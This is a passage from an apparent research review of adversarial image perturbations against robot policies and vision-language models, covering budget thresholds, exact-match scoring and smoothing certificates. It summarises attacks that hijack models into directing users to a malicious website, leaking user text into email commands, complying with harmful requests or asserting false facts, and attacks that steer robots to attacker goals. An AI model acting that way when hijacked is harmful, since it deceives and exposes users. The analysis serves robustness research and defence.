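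The researchers compared two PGD objectives. One pushed only the finished actions away from their normal values, while the other also pushed the five intermediate steps off course. Both used 40 iterations per image. The table gives the displacement of the planned actions and the drop in task success for three LIBERO tasks.

| Task and budget | Displacement, actions only | Drop in success | Displacement, actions and steps | Drop in success |
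|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, 1/255 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Task 1, 2/255 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| Task 1, 3/255 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| Task 2, 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Task 2, 2/255 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Task 3, 1/255 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Task 3, 2/255 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

On task 1 at 3/255, both attacks caused near-total failure, although one displaced the actions 36% further than the other. On tasks 2 and 3 at 1/255, the attacks displaced the actions measurably but caused almost no failures. Displacement can therefore vary at both ends of the success-rate curve while the success rate barely changes.

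Pan and colleagues describe the boundary between success and failure as a smooth threshold, using a logistic curve that depends on displacement instead of the budget. They use the formula to motivate their attack and do not fit it to the results, but it matches task 1 well. With a midpoint of 0.57 and a scale of 0.2, it gives failure rates of 14%, 39%, 86% and 99% at displacements of 0.21, 0.48, 0.94 and 1.41. The measured drops were 17%, 38%, 87% and 98%. A formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit four points, so the match shows only that a smooth threshold is enough to explain them.

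The formula also gives a rough transition width. If displacement rises linearly between the tested budgets, the attack on the finished actions has its 50% point at about 1.5/255 and a width of 1.5/255. For the attack that also targets the intermediate steps, the figures are 1.1/255 and 1.3/255. On this estimate, the transition is about as wide as its threshold, although the rise from no failures to 98% within three brightness levels looks like a jump on the usual scale of budgets.

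Part of the steepness comes from the actions rather than the scoring. Between 1/255 and 2/255, the budget doubled, while displacement on task 1 tripled under one attack and more than quadrupled under the other. The network may respond more strongly once the perturbation reaches a certain size, or the search may have been too coarse at the smallest budget. Pan and colleagues kept the PGD step size at 0.007, or about 1.8/255, which is larger than the 1/255 budget itself. A finer search might have found larger displacements at that budget, which would make the curve less steep.

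The tasks differ in their tolerance for displacement. A displacement of about 0.93 caused a drop of 0.87 on task 1 but only 0.47 on task 3. On task 3 at 2/255, the attack that included the intermediate steps displaced the actions 70% further than the other attack but caused almost the same number of failures. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the size of an error matters less than where it takes the robot. The samples are small, with eight or nine seeds per condition and a few episodes per seed.

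### Separating an internal switch from a scoring threshold

The most direct test would keep the scene fixed by using single camera images from RD-VLA's unattacked runs. For each image, an experimenter could compute a perturbation that succeeds at 4/255 and scale it up from zero in steps of a tenth of a brightness level, without rounding the pixel values. At each step, the experimenter would record the encoder's output, the internal state after every update and the resulting action. Because the robot does not move, any difference in the action would come from the perturbation, provided every step used the same random starting state.

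An internal switch and a scoring threshold would then give different results:

| Measurement | Internal switch | Scoring threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state and action for one image | Jump at a particular budget | Change smoothly |
| Actions from many random starting states, near the threshold | May form two clusters | Form one cluster |
| Effect of 8 or 12 updates near the threshold | May differ strongly | Nearly the same if the state has settled |
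| Budget at which episodes fail when the task tolerates larger errors | Hardly changes | Rises |

If the action jumps, the recordings from the earlier stages show where the jump began. A jump already present in the encoder's output cannot come from the repeated updates, but if the encoder's output changes smoothly and the internal state jumps, the updates caused the jump. Repeating the search for a perturbation at every budget would help, because one fixed direction might miss the jump.

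The experiment in the last row of the table requires full episodes. These should start from identical states and be scored under several definitions of success, such as a wider target area or a longer time limit. Wu and colleagues found that LIBERO's standard saved states don't reproduce a run exactly, because they omit the gripper's internal command and details that alter the rendered image. The missing command alone could change the first action after a restart by 0.148. After adding the missing information, they could replay runs exactly.

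A jump could come from feedback even if the policy responds smoothly to each image, as in the earlier model of a policy that reaches unfamiliar states. The failure budget would then hardly depend on the tolerance, but the actions for a fixed image would change smoothly as the budget grows. Running both parts of the experiment on the same policy would therefore distinguish all three causes.

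## Attacks that must produce one exact output

The effect of a scoring rule is easier to isolate in text than in robot movement, because we can check whether a text matches the attacker's target exactly and also count how many of its words are correct. Most of these attacks target vision-language models, which take an image and a written prompt and answer in text. Such a model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds it to its input before generating the next, so earlier tokens affect later ones, much as a robot's movements change what its camera sees. The attacker alters the image once, and that perturbation affects every token.

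Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because only one result counts as a success. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) tested both goals on the same four models. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, but targeted ones only 2% to 41% of the time. Those targeted attacks only had to produce a description with the right meaning. If the attacker needs an exact text, one wrong token makes the attack fail.

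### The product over tokens

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, write the probability of a whole text as a product. For a target of L tokens y₁ to y_L, a prompt q and a perturbed image x + δ, it is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P\big(y_i \mid x + \delta,\; q,\; y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\big).$$

The probability of producing an exact text is the product of the probabilities of each correct token, given that all earlier tokens are correct, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent. If each of these probabilities equals p, a text of L tokens has probability p to the power L.

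| Probability per token | Exact text, 5 tokens | Exact text, 20 tokens | Exact text, 100 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 0.2 |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 0.02 |

For the same average token probability, uneven probabilities make an exact match less likely. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.90, the chance of producing the exact text is 12%. If one token has a probability of 0.10 and the other nineteen have 0.942, the average is still 0.90, but the chance falls to 3%.

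For a 20-token target, exact success rises from 10% to 90% as p rises from 0.891 to 0.995. The width of the transition depends on how much extra budget it takes to raise p by that amount. In the earlier every-step calculation, a similar requirement mainly raised the threshold and only slightly narrowed the transition.

The product gives the success rate when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities. Many experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so only the ranking matters. If every target token has a probability of 0.6, sampling produces the 20-token text about four times in 100,000 attempts, while greedy decoding produces it every time. With greedy decoding, a single image and prompt therefore have one exact threshold, the smallest budget at which some perturbation makes every target token rank first.

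### One sentence in reply to every prompt

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, report one of the steepest rises in success in any budget sweep. They attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with four goals. The first was to make the model answer any instruction with the same 58-character sentence, which sends the user to a malicious website, using a single altered image. They tested the image on 1,000 instructions not used to build it and counted only exact matches. The other goals were to make the model copy the user's text into a correctly formed email command, comply with harmful requests, and answer 20 questions as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

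| Budget | Fixed sentence | Leaked text | Harmful requests | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 70% |

For the fixed sentence, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% between budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The 1,000 instructions are not independent trials, because they all use the same image. If the search for that image fails, nearly every instruction fails. The jump may therefore mark the budget at which this search starts to work. The search was certainly imperfect, since the success rate for leaked text fell from 80% to 73% when the budget doubled, which could not happen with an ideal attacker. Bailey and colleagues rounded the finished images to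 whole brightness levels, so the only budget they could have tested between 2/255 and 4/255 is 3/255. Repeating the search several times at each of these three budgets would show how much of the jump depends on the search.

Exact matching does not explain the jump either, because success on harmful requests rose from 8% to 76% over the same interval without requiring an exact match. The researchers judged those answers by hand and counted any reasonable effort to comply as a success.

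The 50% point for the false fact was between 32/255 and 64/255, at least eight times that of the fixed sentence. To convey the false fact, the model has to give different but consistent answers to different questions, while the fixed sentence is always the same. Requiring exact wording therefore does not always make an attack harder.

### Replacing one object with another

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make a model mistake the object in a picture for a different one, such as a dog for a cat. They tested Qwen3-VL and the older Qwen2.5-VL on 469 pairs of photographs covering 102 kinds of object. Their attack makes the visual information that reaches the model's language part resemble that of the target photograph.

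The researchers asked the model separate questions about each altered image. For a strict success, the model had to name the target as the main object, confirm that it was present and deny that the original object was there. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers. As a partial-credit score, the researchers also report how often the model merely confirmed that the target was present.

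| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

On Qwen3-VL, almost no attack met the strict standard at 1/255, but 72% did at 16/255. The success rate under this standard therefore rises gradually, with a transition more than 12/255 wide. Its 50% point, estimated by linear interpolation, is near 5.8/255, compared with 2.7/255 for confirming the target.

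A better search would lower these thresholds. The main attack matched four streams of visual information at once. When Zhang and colleagues matched only three of them at 4/255, strict success rose from 38.2% to 50.1%, so the budget needed for 50% success is at most 4/255 with their best search.

A comparison test ran PGD directly on the model's text output to make the model name the target in answer to one question. Strict success stayed at about 24% as the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The stopping rule may be partly responsible, because the search ended as soon as the target label ranked first and did not use any remaining budget to remove the original object.

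Videos were easier to attack than photographs. On 128 pairs of short clips, strict success was 35.9% at 1/255 and 63.3% at 2/255. The videos and photographs came from different collections, so the type of input may not be the only reason for the difference. Strict success at 2/255 stayed between 55% and 63% as the number of sampled frames varied from 4 to 20.

### Whether longer targets need larger budgets

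All the targets in the object-replacement study are one-word labels, so it cannot show how target length affects the threshold. Wang and colleagues say that their attack gets harder as the target text grows, but they do not report success by length. They tested four models on many kinds of output. When the attack only had to make the model deny that a visible object was present, it succeeded at least 99% of the time at 4/255 on every model. When it had to make the model describe a painting with a random sequence of tokens, it succeeded 78% to 90% of the time at 4/255 and 93% to 99% at 16/255. These results are consistent with a higher threshold for longer or less natural texts, but the tasks also used different images and success criteria.

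*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) directly measures how long an exact output an attacker can force, though it does not use an image budget. The attacker changes the numbers inside a language model that represent some of its input tokens. The longest text the attacker could force the model to produce exactly grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked, and in some cases reached about 1,000 tokens. It remains unclear whether longer targets also have sharper thresholds. Testing this would require running attacks on the same images and prompts with targets of several lengths, at closely spaced budgets.

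### Targeted attacks that stay below 50%

Zini and colleagues used much larger budgets than the object-replacement study but had less success. They paired each of 1,000 photographs with another chosen at random and tried to make each model describe the second instead of the first. Another language model judged whether the descriptions matched in meaning. They averaged the results over four runs.

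| Model | Targeted, 13/255 | Targeted, 26/255 | Targeted, 51/255 | Untargeted, 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Success rose gradually on Qwen2.5-VL, changed little on Granite-Vision and FastVLM, and stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. None of these curves shows a jump, but the smallest budget tested was more than three times the 4/255 at which the fixed-sentence attack succeeded, so the curves would not include any steep rise at smaller budgets.

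Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, but a weak search could give the same result. Their attack ran for only 50 steps and used only the vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues ran 500 steps on a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL and reached 66% strict success at 8/255, compared with 9% at 13/255 in Zini and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues, who attacked a Phi-3 model through its text output, made it refuse legitimate questions 97% of the time at 4/255. These comparisons are rough because the models and goals differ, but they suggest that the low plateaus reflect the attack more than the models. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the results only show that this attack needs a budget above 51/255 to reach 10% success, if it can reach 10% at all.

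### Smooth change under an all-or-nothing score

The best-known argument that scoring can create a jump concerns the abilities of language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", such as arithmetic, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the error per token may fall smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

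$$\text{exact-match rate} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p).$$

Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the target. It falls linearly as p rises, but for long targets the exact-match rate stays near zero until p is close to 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Exact accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but edit distance improved smoothly for the same answers. Asking more questions also showed that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, were sometimes right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial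 jumps in image classifiers' scores by giving credit only when every image in a group was classified correctly.

They do not claim that all jumps are artefacts, and later work found some that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a tipping point on two exam-style benchmarks even when the score is the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports abrupt changes in continuous measurements inside models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the formula for detecting jumps. For example, if a task's scores at four model sizes are 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the formula gives a value too low to count as emergent, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

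In an attack, the budget takes the place of model size. The token arithmetic still holds, but treating the tokens as independent is less accurate because one perturbation affects them all. The scoring argument also assumes that p changes smoothly, but in an attack p itself might jump at some budget. Comparing a strict score with a partial one on the same outputs can help separate the effect of scoring from a jump in p.

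The results on Qwen3-VL go against the scoring explanation. The transition is less than 8/255 wide for confirming the target, but more than 12/255 wide for the strict score, which requires three correct answers. The strict score rises more gradually probably because some image pairs need far more budget than others to hide the original object. This is only a partial test, since each of the three answers is itself either right or wrong, and none is a long text.

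Bailey and colleagues report both the exact-match rate and the edit distance for an attack that adds nonsense words to the prompt instead of changing the image. It produced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time, but its outputs were on average just 11.8 character edits away from the target. Most contained the whole sentence followed by extra text, so the exact-match rate left out most of what the attack had achieved. They do not report edit distances for the images at 1/255 and 2/255, so we can't tell whether the 0% scores there also include near misses.

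### When a near miss is worthless

Exact match can still be the right score. Bailey and colleagues chose it because a web address with one wrong character does not work, and strange text might make the user suspicious. In such cases, a jump in exact matches is also a jump in harm, even if the probability of each token rises smoothly. A smoother score would still help predict the jump.

The score has to match the attacker's purpose. A correct link followed by a few stray words may still work, so counting it as a failure understates the risk. For leaked text, Bailey and colleagues required a correct email command but allowed extra text in the message, as long as it included everything the user had written.

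### Steering a robot to a chosen goal

An attack that tries to make a robot copy a target sequence of actions can fail completely, even though many other sequences would also reach the attacker's goal. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) attacked diffusion policies on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, delivering a package by drone in simulation, and indoor navigation in simulation and on a physical robot. The perturbation covered a quarter of the camera image and had a budget of 64/255. One version of the attack was meant to make the policy act as it would if the goal were somewhere else. With this version, the robot reached the attacker's goal in 0 of 40 trials on each task.

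Yin and colleagues examined the causes in the block-pushing task. When they moved the real goal but made no other change to the images, the policy failed in all 40 trials and acted almost as if the goal had not moved. It had learned to reach only one goal, so its actions did not show how to reach another. A larger budget would not solve this problem, because an attack that reproduced those actions perfectly would still miss the goal.

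The other cause was drift. Yin and colleagues tested perturbations that reliably pushed the robot in a chosen direction. When they applied the same perturbation at every step, the robot moved further and further off its line over 150 steps. When a person watched the robot and switched between perturbations to correct its course, the drift stayed small. Operators working this way reached the attacker's goal in all 40 trials on every task.

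The steering effect itself grew gradually with the budget. In the block-pushing task, the perturbation shifted the planned movement in the intended direction 71% of the time at 16/255, 89% at 32/255 and 98% at 64/255. The average shifts at those budgets were 13, 62 and 146 pixels in a workspace 512 pixels wide. At 64/255, a much smaller patch still produced the intended direction 79% of the time, but its shifts were too small for an operator to steer the robot.

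In the simulated navigation task, the perturbations shifted the movement in the intended direction only about 70% of the time. If 20 such decisions all had to be right, the product rule would give a success rate below 0.1%. The operators still succeeded every time because they could correct a wrong movement with the next command, whereas an attack that must produce an exact text cannot correct an error.

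## Guarantees that bound the threshold from below

A successful attack puts only an upper limit on the threshold. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a given budget can succeed, so the threshold cannot be lower than that budget. If a certificate covers budgets up to 1/255 and an attack succeeds at 4/255, the threshold lies between the two.

Proving the shape of a success curve takes both certificates and attacks. Proving that the transition is narrow requires a certificate that even the best attack succeeds less than 10% of the time at, say, 4/255, and an attack that succeeds more than 90% of the time at 5/255. Proving that it is wide requires an attack that succeeds more than 10% of the time at 2/255, and a certificate that no attack succeeds more than 90% of the time at 8/255. Attacks alone can prove neither, because a stronger attack could move the 10% or 90% point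 to a smaller budget.

### Smoothing a single decision

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for large networks without assumptions about their structure. It adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on a certificate that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a label wins on a share p of the copies, that label stays the most common one for every perturbation whose straight-line (L2) length is below

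$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r without changing its shape. Because the old and new clouds overlap, the label's share can fall from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, this certified radius is 0.5.

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to the nearest error, but for the smoothed classifier it is a guaranteed lower bound on that distance. The guarantee does not apply to the original network, so an attack used to find the matching upper bound has to target the smoothed classifier.

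Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, this shows with 95% confidence only that p is at least 99.97%. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.4σ, however robust the classifier is.

Comparing an L2 radius with the L-infinity budgets in attack studies requires a conversion. Changing each of d values by ε produces an L2 length of ε√d, so a radius r guarantees safety only up to ε = r/√d. A typical Atari policy receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values, so √d is 168. A radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety only for changes of up to about 0.003 per value, or 0.76/255.

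The converted guarantee is close to the true L-infinity threshold when many pixels matter about equally. For a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, it is about 80% of the true threshold. If only one pixel matters, the true threshold is 0.5 (127.5/255), and the converted guarantee is 1/168 of that.

### Certifying every action

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied smoothing to policies that give each possible action a score, called a Q-value, and choose the action with the highest score. They average the scores over noisy copies of the observation. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chosen action cannot change as long as the perturbation at that step is shorter than

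$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big).$$

With σ = 0.1 and scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the radius is about 0.014. If the budget is below the smallest radius in the run and the environment is deterministic, the attack cannot change anything. A single step with two nearly equal scores makes this guarantee almost worthless, even if either action would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues point out that in Pong, the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is far away.

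Wu and colleagues therefore also search over the runs that changed actions could produce. They use the radii to find which actions an attacker with a given budget could cause at each step, follow every resulting run, and take the lowest total reward as the guarantee. They then raise the budget to the next value at which another action becomes possible. The guaranteed reward falls in steps, and the method gives the exact budget for each drop. The number of possible runs can grow very quickly, and the method requires a deterministic environment.

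One study tested policies from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway (an Atari game about crossing a road), a pole-balancing task and a driving simulator. Over a wide range of budgets, the guaranteed reward equalled the reward that remained under a PGD attack, so the worst possible result at those budgets is known exactly. On Pong, however, the study's search method gave a guarantee above zero only for small budgets and small amounts of noise. Some policies earned the same reward under attack but had very different guarantees, which attack results alone would not have shown.

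### Certifying the total reward

Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem of near-ties by certifying the outcome of the whole episode. Their policy adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result. If it succeeds with probability p without an attack, its probability of success under attack is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right), \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} .$$

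B is the attacker's total L2 budget for the episode. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time under noise alone is guaranteed to succeed at least 74% of the time at B = σ, 36% at 2σ and 9% at 3σ. For numerical scores, one applies the bound to the probability of reaching each possible score and adds up the results.

The formula looks like the one for a single decision, but the earlier proof does not cover it. If an attacker fixed all perturbations before the episode, the observations could be treated as one long input, and the attack would again only shift the noise distribution. But a real attacker can watch the policy act. The first action may reveal which way the noise pushed the first observation, and the attacker can use that to choose the second perturbation. The second shift then depends on the first noise value, which changes the shape of the distribution.

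Kumar and colleagues proved that the attacker's ability to react to earlier noise does not weaken the guarantee. Because the noise is equally strong in all directions, the worst case depends on the size of a shift but not its direction. Their proof uses this to move the attacker's budget from later steps to earlier ones, without changing the worst-case probability, until all of it is used on one value of the first observation. There is no earlier noise to react to at that point, so the simple formula applies.

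They also constructed a game in which the bound is exact. The game lasts one step, and the reward depends only on whether one noisy value stays below a cut-off. So no better bound can hold for every game, although particular games may be much more robust.

Kumar and colleagues tested smoothed policies with 10,000 episodes per setting on pole balancing, Freeway, a car climbing a hill, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. On pole balancing and Pong, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed policy was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under an actual attack. Attacks on the smoothed policies did much less damage than the guarantee allows, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attacks were weak.

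The guarantee was useless for a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 points. The formula covers the worst case, where one perturbation affects all later rewards, but a perturbation in Pong mostly affects the current point. To lower the average result, an attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of points played, but the policy's tolerance for noise does not grow with the number of points.

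### Budgets per step and per episode

A total L2 budget of 1 over 100 steps lets the attacker make one perturbation of length 1 or 100 perturbations of length 0.1. Robot studies usually set a budget per step instead. With an L2 limit of ε at each of H steps, the total can reach ε√H. A certificate for a total of B therefore covers per-step limits only up to B/√H.

Wu and colleagues give a version of the total-reward certificate for per-step budgets. With σ = 0.1, 100 steps and a per-step budget of 0.01, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the rewards without an attack. With a per-step budget of 0.03, it is at least the 0.13th percentile, which is close to the worst reward in a thousand runs.

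The conversion to L-infinity reduces the guarantee further. The table shows how much change per value a total L2 radius of 0.5 allows.

| What the attacker may alter | Number of values | Guaranteed change per value |
|---|---|---|
| One Atari observation of four frames | 28,224 | 0.76/255 |
| 100 single Atari frames | 705,600 | 0.15/255 |
| One colour image, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 |
| 300 such colour images | 45 million | 0.02/255 |

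Stronger noise would raise the radius only if the policy could still do its task. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time under noise, guaranteeing it 50% success at a budget of 4/255 over 300 colour images would require noise with a standard deviation 45 times the whole brightness range.

### Training for a better certificate

Later work raised the guaranteed rewards by changing either the calculation or the policy. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward directly by solving an optimisation problem, instead of bounding the probability of each score. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) keeps Kumar and colleagues' certificate but trains policies to get higher guarantees from it. CAMP adds a penalty when the scores of the best two actions are too close. Because this penalty made training unstable, the policy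 also learns to imitate a second network that trains without it.

Wang and colleagues compared CAMP with ordinary training on noisy observations. They used 10,000 games for each certificate and total L2 budgets throughout. The Atari figures below are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Noise σ | Effect of CAMP on the guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, one or five frames | 0.2 to 1.0 | Higher at every noise level, mostly at budgets of 0.2 to 0.8; doubled in the best case |
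| Highway driving | 0.4 to 2.0 | Much higher at every noise level |
| Pong, one point | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher, mostly at budgets of 0.04 to 0.25 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher, mostly at budgets of 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Bank Heist (Atari) | 0.05 and 0.1 | Slightly higher, mostly at budgets up to 0.30 |

CAMP did best on pole balancing with five frames and σ = 0.4, where it doubled the guaranteed return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The Atari guarantees are tiny in L-infinity terms. A total budget of 0.25, spread over 100 frames of Pong, comes to 0.08/255 per value.

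They also attacked the policies with PGD and with a variant that chooses its own step sizes, running 1,000 episodes per setting. On the highway task, policies from ordinary noisy training lost much of their return at a budget of 0.4, the smallest tested, while those trained with CAMP and noise did not. In Bank Heist, the ordinary policies' return fell quickly as the budget grew, and CAMP slowed the decline. Policies for the Atari games generally withstood the attacks better than policies for the other tasks.

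In all environments, returns under attack were higher than the guaranteed returns. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the certificate covering the worst case and to the attacks using their budget from the first step instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most harm. The gap between attacked and guaranteed returns therefore partly reflects a weak attack.

Their measurements also show why certifying every action rarely works. Over 10,000 games of pole balancing, the smallest difference between the scores of the best two actions was at most 0.0002 with CAMP and zero with ordinary training, so an almost arbitrarily small perturbation could have changed an action at some point in these games. CAMP also roughly doubled the training time in most environments, and it works only for policies that choose from a fixed list of actions, which excludes robot arms with continuous movements.

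### Learned attackers

An attacker that plans ahead can lower the upper end of the bracket. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker that accepts a harmless-looking action now because it leads the agent towards a trap.

An earlier method used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that chose the perturbation directly. This worked for robots with a few sensor readings but was impractical for images, because the attacker had to learn to output a whole image at every step.

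Sun and colleagues split the task between a learned "director" and an "actor". The director sets how the agent's action probabilities should change, which takes at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. The actor then uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that pushes the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. They prove that an optimal attack always exists among these extreme changes, so the search can leave out smaller ones. The method did more damage than earlier attacks in all the Atari games and simulated robot tasks they tested.

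The proof concerns the attacker's goal, which training may fail to reach, so a learned attacker also gives only an upper bound on the threshold. Closing the gap between this bound and the certified lower bound would require training such an attacker against a smoothed policy, with the same total L2 budget as the certificate. Kumar et al. and Wang et al. instead attacked their smoothed policies with step-by-step searches.

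### An information limit for robot policies

For VLAs, Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, proves a limit of a different kind. It is a ceiling on how robust any policy can be, so it could only bound the threshold from above. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If A\* is an expert's action, A the policy's action on the clean image X, and Ã its action on the attacked image X̃ = X + δ, then

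$$\underbrace{I(A^*;A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A;\tilde A) - I(A;\delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X;\tilde X).$$

H(A\*) is the amount of information in the expert's actions, so the policy's information about those actions cannot exceed it. The proof also uses the fact that processing data cannot create information, which means the clean and attacked actions cannot share more information than the clean and attacked images do.

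Tai estimated each term for OpenVLA on the four LIBERO task sets, using ten-step PGD and three seeds.

| Budget | Capability | Robustness | Ceiling for their sum | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6.5 nats | 1.24 nats | 5,996 nats | 5,988 nats |
| 4/255 | 6.5 nats | 1.31 nats | 4,959 nats | 4,951 nats |
| 8/255 | 6.5 nats | 1.29 nats | 3,927 nats | 3,919 nats |
| 16/255 | 6.5 nats | 1.30 nats | 2,914 nats | 2,906 nats |

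The slack is thousands of nats because an image contains far more information than a seven-number action. Tai also derived a tighter ceiling that counts only the information in the image encoder's output. At 8/255, this reduces the slack to between 76 and 138 nats, which is still about ten times the sum the ceiling is meant to limit.

A better estimate of the image term could not make the limit predict OpenVLA's collapse. The expert's actions alone contribute about 25 to 27 nats to the limit, while capability and robustness together never exceeded 11, so the inequality would hold even if the attack erased all information about the image. The measured robustness also barely changes between 2/255 and 16/255, although Tai cites earlier work in which OpenVLA's success fell from 95% to under 5% at 16/255. Even a tight limit on this quantity would therefore be little help in predicting when the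 robot starts to fail.

The ceiling estimates also treat the perturbation as random noise. But a PGD perturbation depends on the image and may preserve nearly all the information, so the true slack could be even larger.

### Whether a certificate can show a jump

For any policy, the success rate guaranteed by policy smoothing falls from 90% to 10% as the perturbation budget grows by 2.56σ. Wang and colleagues note that guaranteed returns drop rapidly to zero as the budget grows, but this drop follows from the formula and isn't evidence that the policy itself collapses.

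The theorem limits how steep the true curve of a smoothed policy can be. Suppose the strongest attack leaves the policy with 90% success at one total budget and 10% at a larger one. Shrinking every perturbation of the larger attack by the same factor gives an attack that fits the smaller budget, so it leaves at least 90% success. Treating this weaker attack as part of the environment lets the theorem apply to the difference between the two budgets. That difference must be at least 2.56σ to bring success down to 10%, so the added noise rules out a drop this large over a narrower range of budgets.

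For small control tasks, this limit is enough to rule out a jump. With σ = 0.6 in pole balancing, the transition for reaching any given score must be at least 1.54 wide, wider than the whole range of budgets Wang and colleagues tested. For images and L-infinity budgets, the limit is too weak to do so. In one-point Pong with σ = 0.1 and 100 frames, it rules out only transitions narrower than 0.08/255, so success could still collapse within a single brightness level.

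Proving that a jump exists is harder, because the guaranteed reward has to stay high until just below the budget at which an attack succeeds. Wu and colleagues' search comes closest to doing this, because it gives the exact budget at which each drop in the guaranteed reward occurs. If an attack causes the same drop at the same budget, the drop is real. One such match would locate the threshold for a single deterministic run, but a success curve would require matches from many starting positions.

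The bracket for a VLA is much too wide for either purpose. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, RD-VLA succeeded in 73.8% of episodes under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If that noise was normally distributed and drawn afresh at every step, policy smoothing guarantees at least 50% success up to a total L2 budget of 0.032. Spread evenly over 300 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 0.0012/255 per value. Without the noise, PGD reduced the same policy to zero success at 4/255 per value, which is more than 3,000 times as large.
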